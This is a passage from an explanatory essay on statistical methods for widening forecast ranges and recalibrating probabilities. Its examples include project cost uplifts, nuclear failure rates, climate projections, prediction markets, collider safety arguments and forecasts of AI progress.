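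The normal curve from history needs no old forecasts, so an analyst with a long history of outcomes but only a few past forecasts can still use it. If a quantity has typically changed by 20% over five years, the method uses 20% as the standard deviation for a forecast five years ahead. It came second for eight quantities, often with a score close to the best method's.

None of these methods works if the size of the errors changes. Kaack and colleagues call stable errors an essential requirement, citing *Empirical prediction intervals revisited* (Lee and Scholtes, 2013). They doubt that energy forecasts meet it, because the agency keeps revising its models while technology, markets and regulation change.

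### Moving the estimate as well as the range

Past errors often lean to one side. Widening a range makes room for such a lean on both sides of the estimate, including the side where outcomes seldom fall. Shifting the estimate deals with it directly. The mean squared error splits exactly into the two parts:

mean of x² = (mean of x)² + variance of x

For the construction firm's five projects, x has a mean of 1.32 and a standard deviation of 1.31, which together make up the typical error of 1.86. The crude rule widened the 95% range for the next project, estimated at 100 million, to 64 to 136 million. If the firm instead adds 1.32 stated standard deviations to the estimate and multiplies the stated standard deviation by 1.31, the range becomes 88 to 139 million. This range is 30% narrower and excludes costs between 64 and 88 million, which the firm's record gives little reason to expect.

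The UK Treasury applies a pure shift to estimates for public projects. Its *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, which draws on a review of past procurement by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald (2002), lists percentage uplifts for estimated cost and duration. The adjusted cost is the estimate times (1 + uplift).

| Type of project | Added to capital cost | Added to duration |
|---|---|---|
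| Standard buildings | 2 to 24% | 1 to 4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 4 to 51% | 2 to 39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 3 to 44% | 1 to 20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 6 to 66% | 3 to 25% |
| Equipment and development | 10 to 200% | 10 to 54% |

The upper figure reflects the average overrun of past projects, measured against an early estimate, and appraisers move towards the lower figure as they deal with the causes of overruns. The two figures therefore do not form an uncertainty range. A standard road bridge estimated at £100 million would start at £144 million and might end at £103 million. Half of all projects could still exceed the adjusted estimate.

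*The Green Book (2026)*, the current edition of the UK government's appraisal manual, still requires appraisers to raise their estimates of costs and durations and lower their estimates of benefits. They deal with risk and uncertainty separately. The *Green Book supplementary guidance* treats the generic percentages as a fallback for appraisers who lack good data from similar projects.

Reference class forecasting uses the whole distribution of past overruns. The planner chooses a group of comparable finished projects, lists how far each exceeded its estimate, and finds the uplift, the percentage to add to the new estimate, that matches the risk of overrun the funder will accept. Guidance that the economist Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI prepared for the UK Department for Transport in 2004 put the uplift for rail projects at 40% for a 50% chance of staying within budget, 57% for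 an 80% chance and 68% for a 90% chance. A railway estimated at £100 million would therefore have a middle estimate of £140 million and a 10% chance of costing more than £168 million, so most of the correction raises the estimate rather than widening the range around it.

Such uplifts are hard to check later because managers may spend the extra money once it is in the budget. A project that ends near its adjusted budget therefore does not prove that the adjustment was right.

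Shifting a forecast to correct for past bias helps only if the bias persists. Kaack and colleagues found that it mostly did not persist in energy forecasting. Correcting the reference projection for its typical past error improved it for coal production and residential energy use but made it worse for most other quantities. Assuming no change from the latest value did better than the uncorrected reference projection for 10 of the 18 quantities. Bias may be more persistent in project cost estimates because the reasons for estimating low stay the same. A sponsor who wants approval for a railway has a motive to keep the estimate down, whereas an energy agency has no obvious motive to keep overestimating electricity sales.

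Clemen and Lichtendahl's study of space debris experts shows the same contrast. For a new expert from the same population, their model gives a 94% chance that the upper side of the range is too short and an 80% chance that the lower side is. Its middle estimates of the correction are 5.07 for the upper side and 1.83 for the lower. The direction in which to move the central estimate is much less certain, with only a 62% chance that it should go down. The study covers only seven experts on one subject, but it suggests that an analyst can more safely borrow a widening factor from other people's records than a shift in the central estimate.

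### Reading a 90% range as a 60% range

Nuclear engineers had to estimate failure rates for pumps, valves and pipes long before they had recorded enough failures to calculate them. The Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government report, gave ranges for these rates from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Several later assessments of nuclear plants treated the same limits as the 20th and 80th percentiles, on the ground that the experts had been overconfident. People usually associate the practice with the nuclear engineer George Apostolakis, who discussed it in a 1985 article, *The Broadening of Failure Rate Distributions in Risk Analysis*.

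In a normal distribution, the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean and the 80th lies 0.842 above it, so the implied inflation factor is 1.645/0.842, or 1.95. This is close to the 1.9 that Shlyakhter's u = 1 gives for a 90% range.

Failure rates are usually lognormal, so the factor applies to their logarithms. Suppose a valve's median failure rate is 1 in 1,000 per year, with a 90% range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The correction widens the range to about 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 11. The median stays the same, but the mean rises about sixteenfold, from 2.7 to 42 in 1,000. A risk assessment that uses mean rates would therefore show a much more dangerous plant, without any new evidence that valves fail more often.

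*On Broadening Failure Rate Distributions in PRA Uncertainty Analyses* (Martz, 1984) compared the practice with a statistical model that separates real differences between failure rates from the experts' biases. In one case, the model justified raising the share in each tail from 5% to at most 12%, rather than the rule's 20%, which corresponds to widening by a factor of 1.4. In another, the rule's curve was more than a hundred times as broad as the model's. Both cases suggest that the rule overcorrects, although Martz compared it with another method, not with later failures.

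In 2008, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published estimates of how often reactor cooling pipes break, based on middle values and 5th and 95th percentiles from twelve experts. The NRC found that widening every expert's range could produce "large, unsupportable increases" in the mean and the upper limit, so it widened only the unusually narrow ranges. Without any widening, the estimates would have been modestly lower.

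The regulator's figures make its reluctance easy to understand. For the largest breaks in pressurised-water reactors, the group's 90% range already ran from 3.5 in 100 billion to 8.1 in 100 million per year, a factor of about 2,300. Applying the factor of 1.95 to its logarithm would increase that to nearly 4 million. But singling out the narrowest ranges may single out the person who knows most, and if all the panel's members are overconfident by the same amount, none of them will stand out.

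Brothers (2005), in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, doubted whether the ranges needed any correction. The experts had been overconfident on almanac questions in a training exercise, which does not prove that they are overconfident about pipes. The interviewers had also asked for ratios to a known case instead of direct probabilities, which may reduce overconfidence. These are reasonable grounds for a smaller correction than laboratory studies suggest, but the record of physical measurements makes it hard to believe that expertise removes the need for one.

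The smallest breaks happen often enough to compare the estimates with experience:

| Small breaks per 10,000 reactor-years | Experts' 90% range | Experts' mean | Observed up to 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling-water reactors | 0.33 to 23 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Pressurised-water reactors | 6.9 to 230 | 73 | 36 |

Both observed rates fall well inside the ranges, but this is hardly an independent test because many of the experts had started from the same operating experience. For larger breaks, where the experts disagreed most, there were no events to count.

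### When a 90% model range is only "likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has used a similar downgrade. In its 2013 report, the panel gave the range that held the middle 90% of climate model projections the label "likely", which it defines as a chance of at least 66%. It did so because the models do not cover every source of uncertainty and may share the same faults. For the scenario with the highest emissions, the likely warming between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100 was 2.6 to 4.8 degrees, with a middle estimate of 3.7.

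With a normal distribution, 66% of outcomes lie within 0.95 standard deviations of the mean and 90% lie within 1.645, so the implied widening factor is 1.645/0.95, or 1.7. A 90% range for that scenario would run from 1.8 to 5.6 degrees. Since "likely" means at least 66%, 1.7 is the largest factor the wording allows. The panel may have had a smaller one in mind, but a reader cannot tell how much smaller.

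Nobody will be able to check the range until the end of the century, and then only if emissions have roughly followed the scenario. For global temperature, the panel's 2021 report instead combined the models with observed warming and other evidence, and gave the resulting range a 90% chance of containing the outcome. New evidence about global temperature itself had made a general allowance for unreliable models less necessary.

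### A coverage guarantee without a curve

Conformal prediction, a method popular in machine learning, turns an error record into a range without assuming a normal, exponential or Student-t shape. In its simplest form, the analyst ignores the signs of n past errors and sorts them by size. For a range with a claimed chance of 1 − α, the half-width is the error in position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

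With 19 past errors and a claimed chance of 90%, k is 18, so the second-largest past error sets the width. If the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20, it has an 18-in-20 chance of being no larger than the 18th-smallest past error.

The construction firm's past errors were 0.5, 0.6, 1.2, 2.5 and 3.0 standard deviations. A 90% range would require the sixth-smallest error, and the firm has only five. The widest range the method can give is 3.0 standard deviations to each side, or 70 to 130 million, which has a guaranteed 5 in 6 chance of containing the outcome. A 90% range needs at least 9 past projects, a 95% range 19 and a 99% range 99. Shlyakhter's curve gives a 99% range from a much shorter record, but only by replacing the missing data with an assumption about the tail.

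The guarantee requires the old errors and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally probable. Clemen and Lichtendahl make the same assumption when they apply an expert's record to the next question. Errors in economic forecasts from before and after 2007 were not exchangeable. The errors in the population projections for 1985 might be exchangeable with each other, but not with the error of a projection for 2005, which depends on the wars and migrations of other years.

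Even when the assumption holds, the promised coverage is an average over many records and many new cases. A firm's ranges could reach 90% coverage overall while containing the outcome for every office block but only half of its tunnels.

### The same project under each rule

The stated 90% range for the construction firm's next project is 84 to 116 million. The table shows the range each rule would give instead, and how well the rule has performed elsewhere.

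| Rule | What it needs | 90% range (millions) | Evidence from later outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale factor | several estimates of the same cost | none from one estimate | a large miss for the neutron's lifetime in 2010 |
| 5th and 95th percentiles read as 20th and 80th | judgement | 68 to 132 | no direct test; too wide by Martz's model |
| 90% range called "likely" | judgement | 72 to 128 | outcome due in 2081–2100 |
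| Normal curve from past errors | error record | 69 to 131 | better than published scenarios for US energy |
| The same, with a shift | error record with a lasting lean | 92 to 135 | shifting made most US energy forecasts worse |
| Conformal prediction | at least 9 past errors | none; 70 to 130 at 83% | guaranteed on average if errors are exchangeable |
| Treasury uplift for a standard building | table from other projects | none; single figure of 102 to 124 | has no coverage to check |

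Most of the ranges are similar because the firm's past errors happened to be nearly twice as large as stated, and the judgement-based rules widen everyone's ranges by about that much. Those rules leave ranges far too narrow when the record is worse. The US energy scenarios held 14% of outcomes, and would have held about 27% if they had been 1.95 times as wide. Bailey studied the physical standards of six national laboratories and found their stated uncertainties almost exactly right. Widening a 90% range by the same factor there would make it hold the true value more than 99% of the time.

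## Widening a probability instead of a quantity

The rules so far widen a range around something that people can later measure, such as a cost or a temperature. But many risk estimates are single probabilities, like a 1 in 1,000 chance that a dam will fail within fifty years, and these have no normalised error. After fifty years, people will know whether the dam failed, but not whether the right figure was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, so there is no true value to subtract the estimate from. The engineer may also not have given a standard deviation to divide by.

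Shlyakhter's correction for extreme sea levels avoided this problem because the probability came from a projection in centimetres. He could widen the projection and calculate the new chance of a rise above 150 centimetres. This can't be done when an expert simply judges an event to be unlikely.

Outcomes can test a set of probabilities, but not a single one. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines forecasts as calibrated if their probabilities add up to the number of events that happen. A forecaster who gives ten events a 60% chance and another ten a 90% chance should see about 15 of the 20 happen. A forecaster who gave all 20 a 75% chance would pass the same test, so analysts usually also check how often events happened at each stated probability.

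People use "widening" for at least four calculations on a probability. They may stretch a range around it, average over that range, move the probability towards a less extreme value, or allow for a mistake in the argument behind it. The results can differ by a factor of hundreds.

### Log-odds

Stretching a range of probabilities directly soon produces impossible values. If an expert gives 5%, with a range of 1 to 9%, doubling the width gives −3 to 13%. Analysts avoid this by converting each probability p to log-odds:

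L = ln(p/(1 − p))

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds, and its natural logarithm, L, can be any real number. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)) converts L back to a probability between 0 and 1.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.2 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.6 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.9 |
| 1 in a million | 1 to 999,999 | −13.8 |

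Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. For small probabilities the odds almost equal the probability, so the log-odds scale is nearly the same as the plain logarithm that nuclear engineers use for failure rates.

### Stretching the range

Suppose the engineer puts the dam's chance of failure at 1 in 1,000 and thinks the odds could be wrong by a factor of 3 either way, which gives a range of 0.033% to 0.3%. A factor of 3 in the odds is 1.1 in log-odds. Doubling the width makes that 2.2, or a factor of 9, so the range becomes 0.011% to 0.9% and the central estimate stays at 0.1%.

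Widening a range by an inflation factor k means raising the factor that multiplies and divides the odds to the power k. Shlyakhter's inflation factor for a 90% range with u = 3 is 3.8, which would turn a factor of 3 on the odds into a factor of 65. The engineer's range would then run from 0.0015% to 6.1%.

It is harder to say what a range around a probability should contain. A valve's failure rate is a long-run frequency, so enough years of operation will show whether it lay inside the stated limits. A catastrophe that can happen only once has no such frequency. Its range can still describe how far an expert's estimate might move with more information, or how much several models disagree. But nobody can count how many such ranges were right, so any inflation factor for them has to come from other kinds of estimates.

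### Averaging over the range

Suppose three models of the dam put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the engineer trusts them equally. The median is 1 in 1,000, but the overall chance of failure is the average, 0.37%, or about 1 in 270. The most pessimistic model contributes nine-tenths of that. Replacing the most optimistic figure with zero would hardly change the result, because a small probability can rise much further than it can fall.

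The same thing happens with a continuous range. If the log-odds follow a normal distribution and the engineer's range is a 90% range, widening it has these effects:

| Width | 90% range | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.033 to 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Doubled | 0.011 to 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.24% |
| Multiplied by 3.8 | 0.0015 to 6.1% | 0.1% | 1.4% |

The mean is the relevant figure for a decision about a single event because it is the overall chance that the event will happen, given all the possible probabilities. If the middle of the range is below 50%, widening the range raises the mean, and so the probability used for the decision, even though the middle stays the same. If the middle is above 50%, widening lowers the mean.

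This is a mistake if the expert's figure was already a mean. An engineer who would accept a bet at 999 to 1 has presumably taken every doubt into account. Widening the range while keeping the mean at 0.1% would require lowering the median, from about 0.08% to 0.04% if the width doubles. Experts seldom say whether their figure is a mean or a median.

The mean also depends on the shape of the tail. Replacing the normal curve with a Student-t with ν = 2, close to what Bailey found for nuclear data, gives a 90% range slightly narrower than the doubled one but a mean of about 0.7%, three times as high. More than half of that mean comes from a chance of about 1 in 200 that the probability is really above 50%. An analyst with no evidence about the far tail of the log-odds has little basis for a figure like that.

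### Pulling towards 50%

Forecasters who make many predictions leave a record from which an analyst can estimate a correction. The usual formula has two numbers, a and b:

ln(p\*/(1 − p\*)) = a + b · ln(p/(1 − p))

Here p is the stated probability and p\* the corrected one. The analyst chooses the a and b that best fit past outcomes. The recalibration slope b is below 1 if past forecasts were too extreme and above 1 if they were too cautious. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, the corrected odds are the square root of the stated odds, so 90% becomes 75%, 10% becomes 25%, 0.1% becomes 3.1%, and 50% stays the same.

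Prediction markets provide very large records. On exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents suggests a 70% chance. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, fitted slopes to trades up to the end of 2025, drawn from a set of 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts. For Kalshi's political contracts a week before the result, the slope was 1.83, which turns 70% into 83%, ignoring a. For weather contracts in their last hour, the slope was 0.69, which turns 70% into 64%.

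The direction of the correction therefore depends on the subject and on how far ahead the forecast is made. More than a month ahead, five of Kalshi's six categories had slopes between 1.2 and 1.74, and the sixth was close to 1. Long-range prices were mostly too near 50%, so the correction would lower the stated probability of an unlikely event.

These slopes are also hard to apply to a new subject. Le's statistical model described the six categories well but did poorly at predicting the slopes of a category left out of the fit. About half of the variation in slopes was estimation noise. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) adds that a single curve for a whole market can hide opposite errors, for instance in cheap and expensive contracts.

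People answering quickly have much lower slopes. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) asked nearly 2,000 military and civilian security officials, mostly from NATO countries and their partners, how likely various statements were to be true. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain about every statement.

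The two pairs of figures give b ≈ 0.24 and a ≈ −0.24. That correction would turn 1 in 1,000 into 13% and 1 in a million into 3%. Neither result is believable, because the officials were giving quick answers, mostly about current facts such as defence spending, and a line through their answers at 10% and 90% can't reliably correct a carefully calculated probability of one in a million. The market slopes have a similar limit, because Le left out prices below 5 cents and above 95.

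Other forecasters need a weaker correction, or the opposite one. In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, events that forecasters gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time. Friedman also cites an analysis in which 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident.

### Pulling towards a base rate

A slope below 1 moves probabilities toward 50%, which assumes that someone who knows nothing should answer 50%. That is reasonable for a question with two evenly matched answers, but not for a lottery. If 1,000 tickets each have a 0.1% chance of winning the only prize, a slope of 0.5 raises each ticket's chance to 3.1%, which implies about 31 winners.

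The alternative is to pull the forecast towards a base rate q, the share of comparable cases in which the event happened:

ln(p\*/(1 − p\*)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) + b · [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))]

This is the same formula as before with a = (1 − b) · ln(q/(1 − q)). With b = 0.5, a forecast of 0.1% moves halfway to the base rate in log-odds:

| Base rate | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% |
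| 1% | 0.32% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.032% |

Although b is the same throughout, the results differ by a factor of almost 100, and one is lower than the original forecast. For a small probability, the choice of base rate can easily matter more than the slope. Omitting the term a amounts to assuming a base rate of 50%, which is implausible for dams.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

A calculated probability of one in a billion assumes that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the chance of a mistake may be far larger than the probability itself. They write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, and split the probability in two:

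P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

A safety report estimates only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. The total probability also includes the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. For example, the report might put P(X | A) at one in a billion. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening when it is, that possibility adds one in a million. The total is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

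The estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw rests on several kinds of evidence. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but according to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions were due to honest errors, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where an arithmetic mistake can kill, 1 to 2% of administered drugs had the wrong dose. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

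None of these figures measures errors in catastrophe assessments, and many of the errors would not change a paper's conclusion. So Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of a flaw from separate probabilities that the theory is adequate, that the model built on it is adequate, and that the calculations are correct. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test shows how a model can fail even when the theory is sound. Its designers expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left out the reactions of one form of lithium.

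One application of this is the safety of particle colliders. A 1999 paper put the risk that one American collider would turn the Earth into "strange matter", a hypothetical dense material, at less than 2 in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, more than a million times the estimated risk.

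The argument did turn out to have a gap. It relied partly on the survival of planets and stars as evidence of safety, but nobody could have observed a universe in which their own planet had been destroyed. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected limit was less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the original.

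The legal scholar Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes a similar history for black holes. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could create one. In 2001 two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva could, under certain assumptions. A 2003 report concluded that any such black holes would evaporate, but a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned this the next year. A new study in 2008 relied mainly on astronomical evidence instead. Johnson considers a very low calculated probability almost meaningless when the chance of a mistake is so much larger.

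These cases support a high chance of a flaw, but they provide little evidence about P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The Earth has survived several failed safety arguments, but that is also weak evidence, for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom gave. The final answer is almost proportional to P(X | not A). If this chance were one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in the original example would be only 2 in a billion. Ord and colleagues call it the hardest part of the formula to estimate, and their 1 in 1,000 is an illustration.

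They answer several objections. Extra uncertainty could lower a probability as well as raise it, but when the stated figure is one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher. When the stated probability is close to 1, the correction lowers it. A further argument for safety can also be wrong, but if it is independent of the earlier ones, it reduces the chance that they all fail. The 2008 black hole study used three lines of argument for this reason. They also accept that their own reasoning may be flawed, but say that even if it had a 90% chance of being wrong, the estimate should still rise from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

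They also don't think tiny probabilities are always suspect. Lottery operators depend on them every week, but they have the rules and a long record of draws to support the figures. A reader of a one-off safety assessment has no such rules or record to rely on.

The calculations differ greatly in how they change large and small probabilities. Below, the average is over a 90% range that extends a factor of 9 in odds either way, the slope is 0.69 with a = 0, and the allowance for a flaw uses the two chances of 1 in 1,000.

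| Stated probability | Average over the range | Slope | Allowance for a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 18% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.24% | 0.84% | 0.1% |
| 1 in a billion | 2.4 in a billion | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in a million |

Allowing for a possible flaw in the argument sets a minimum for very small probability estimates but barely changes larger ones. It therefore does little to correct an estimate of a few per cent, unless the argument's chance of being wrong is much higher than 1 in 1,000.

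### Does doubt justify a higher probability?

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects to a style of argument that can look much like this one. He criticizes strong claims about the distant future, such as the claim that humanity faces a high risk of extinction now but will be extremely safe for a million years or more if it survives the next few centuries. Some defenders reply that the stakes are so enormous that even a 1% chance of such a claim being true is enough to matter, but Thorstad answers that they still need evidence for the 1%.

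His argument is partly arithmetical. Countless stories about the future are incompatible with one another, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so most of them must be extremely improbable. He invents one in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and would give it a probability below 1 in 10^100. A detailed claim also combines several claims, and each one lowers the probability that they are all true.

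The same arithmetic limits the allowance for a flawed argument. At most a million mutually exclusive catastrophes can each have a one in a million chance, so an analyst cannot assign that minimum probability to every catastrophe someone describes. Ord and colleagues concede a related point about dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

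Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticises, replied in the comments that people reasonably disagree about which claims start out implausible, and that Thorstad therefore cannot treat his own low starting probabilities as the default and demand extensive argument from everyone else. He also accused Thorstad of ignoring the chance that his own model of the future is wrong, for example by assuming that people will not settle other star systems within two thousand years.

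Both have a point, but they disagree about P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the argument for safety is flawed. That number has to come from evidence about the particular danger, not from a widening rule. If physicists know a process that could lead to disaster and have only one argument that it won't, a flaw in that argument leaves a real danger to assess. If nobody has proposed a workable process, a flaw in a proof of safety barely changes the risk. Doubt about an estimate justifies a higher probability only to the extent that the alternatives are credible.

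### How often unlikely events happen

Widening usually makes small probabilities larger, which makes the estimates worse if forecasters already overstate them. There is good evidence of such overstatement in betting, where outsiders tend to win less often than their odds imply, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias.

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, studied 313,972 Kalshi prices from 2021 to April 2025 and found that low prices overstated the chance of an event. People who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average. Even after allowing for fees, that means the events happened less than half as often as the prices implied. A line fitted to all the prices gives an event priced at 5 cents about a 3.4% chance. The paper reproduces this pattern with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overstate small probabilities.

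Part of the bias may come from the exchange's minimum price of 1 cent, which makes an event with a one in a million chance look like a 1% chance if anyone buys the contract. The bias seems to have weakened in 2025. The two Kalshi studies differ on weather. Le found prices too extreme in the last two days, whereas Bürgi and colleagues fitted a line in which cheap weather contracts pay off too rarely. Le excluded the cheapest contracts, which may account for some of the difference.

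Forecasting tournaments avoid the price limit but settle far fewer questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 results from a 2022 tournament with 172 questions. Assuming no change did at least as well as the individual forecasters, partly because many unlikely events did not happen. But AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, had given that a 2.3% chance, and the subject experts had given it 8.6%.

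One such surprise is not remarkable, because if each of 38 independent questions had a possible outcome with a 2.3% chance, at least one of those outcomes would occur 59% of the time. Better evidence of a real error is that superforecasters also gave low chances to the results on three other AI tests, averaging 9.7% across the four. But all four results depended on the same rapid progress, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent misses would be.

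The date on which someone counts the outcomes can also distort the record. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) simulated a perfect forecaster of 100,000 events that could happen at any time, and found that the forecaster's measured calibration changed with the date of the count. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 1,000 events a 1% chance of happening within ten years. After five years, about five of the events will have happened, and only those five questions will have an answer, because the others can't resolve to "no" until the ten years are up. The forecaster therefore appears to have given a 1% chance to things that always happen. The Olympiad question, which was about the year of AI's first gold medal, is open to the same bias because only a win could settle it early.

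The officials in Friedman's survey and the traders on Kalshi erred in opposite directions at low probabilities. Statements that the officials gave a 10% chance of being true were true about 30% of the time, while events priced at 10 cents or less on Kalshi happened less than half as often as the prices implied. The mix of questions could explain part of this difference. If half the statements in a survey are true, people who know little will often give a low probability to a true one. An exchange lists thousands of outcomes that nobody expects, and most of them never happen.

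For probabilities well below 1%, such records soon become too short to check the estimates. If none of 300 independent events happens, an analyst can conclude with 95% confidence that their average chance was below 1%. The same check takes about 3,000 events for a chance of 1 in 1,000, and about three million for 1 in a million.

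## Choosing an error record for a risk that has no precedent

No forecast of an AI catastrophe has come true, and those that run to 2100 cannot be proved wrong for another seventy years, so there are no errors to collect. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes threats to humanity's survival as a subject where feedback on accuracy is slow and there are few good proxies for long-run outcomes. Even forecasts of when AI will match human workers have this problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) finds that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration.

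An analyst who wants to correct an estimate of AI catastrophe has to borrow an error record from another subject, and the choice of record largely determines how much the range widens. Physical measurements give a u of about 1, which doubles the width of a 95% range. Population and energy projections give a u of about 3, which makes the range about four times as wide.

### What makes a record worth borrowing

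The error record should come from past estimates of the same kind as the new one. A physical measurement can be wrong because of a flaw in the experiment, whereas a forecast can also be wrong because of a later war or invention. Estimates of AI catastrophe can fail in both ways. They are also probabilities of a single event, so yes-or-no forecasts are a closer match than measured quantities. However, the available records of such forecasts are too short to test probabilities far below 1%.

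The error record should also come from comparable forecasters, with their answers combined in a comparable way. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included 169 superforecasters and subject experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, taking the median of their forecasts improved on individual accuracy by about one standard deviation. A factor calculated from individuals' errors would probably widen the range around a group's median forecast too much.

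Some group ranges are also wider than their members' ranges before any widening for past errors. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts and found that about half of the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. Since variances add, the standard deviation of a distribution covering the whole panel is about 1.4 times that of a typical member's distribution.

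The forecasts in the record should have about the same horizon as the new one. Dividing errors by the stated standard deviation removes the effect of horizon only if forecasters widen their ranges correctly as they look further ahead. In the energy record, the normalised errors were about the same for projections three, five and seven years ahead. This mildly supports applying the record to a ten-year forecast, but gives little support for applying it to one that runs to 2100.

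A record also needs enough independent cases. Hundreds of errors with a common cause, like those in the energy projections for 1990, may count as only a few independent ones. The worst misses have to stay in the record, unless an analyst could have recognised them on the day of publication. Collecting only famous failures makes forecasters look worse than they are.

### Physics, projections and safety analyses

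No available record meets all these conditions:

| Record | What people estimated | How far ahead | Cases | Worst misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical measurements | fixed quantities | not a forecast | 340 pairs | errors of 10 or more left out |
| Population projections | national populations | more than a decade | 114 or 133 countries, one target year | 19 or 30% left out |
| Energy projections | production and use by sector | 3 to 7 years | about 130 sectors per edition, one target year | about a quarter left out |
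| Safety analyses | small chances of an accident | one flight or one year of operation | few with a known outcome | over-represented |
| AI progress | test scores, dates, yes-or-no events | months to a few years | dozens, with shared causes | mostly kept |

The record of errors in measuring physical constants is the cleanest, but the value of a constant does not depend on future events, as the risk of an AI catastrophe does. Forecasters of AI catastrophe get much less feedback than physicists, so they probably don't judge their uncertainty any better. A u of 1 is therefore a reasonable minimum for them, although nobody has measured their u.

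Population and energy projections depend on politics, technology and human choices, as the effects of AI will. But Shlyakhter had to assume that the stated ranges were 68% ranges, and he left out the largest errors. Assuming a percentage higher than 68% or including those errors would have raised u, so a u of 3 is not an upper limit.

Safety analyses of complex technology are closest in subject, since they estimate small chances of disaster in things people have built. After the Space Shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Two of the programme's 135 flights, about 1 in 68, ended in disaster. The managers were wrong by a factor of about 1,500 and the engineers were nearly right, so a single correction for "Shuttle risk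 estimates" would have been useless for both.

The nuclear experts who estimated how often small cooling pipes break did well, though they had operating experience to start from. Most analyses of rare accidents are never checked against later experience. Failures lead to inquiries, but there is nothing to report when an analysis correctly puts a risk at one in a million. Safety analyses can therefore show that thousandfold errors happen, but not how often.

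### How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Forecasts of AI progress concern the same technology as estimates of AI risk, and often come from the same people. In an early example from 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on four AI tests. They expected the best model a year later to solve about 13% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, but it solved about half. They also underestimated scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and slightly overestimated progress on a test of recognising deliberately altered images.

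The 2022 tournament is more useful because the Forecasting Research Institute has published the probabilities that participants gave to the actual results. Besides MATH and MMLU, the AI questions covered QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long passages, and the year in which AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If each probability is read as the chance of a result at least that good, and the forecasts are treated as normal distributions, it can be converted to a normalised error x:

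| AI measure | Superforecasters' probability | x | Domain experts' probability | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 1.3 | 21.4% | 0.8 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 1.5 | 25% | 0.7 |
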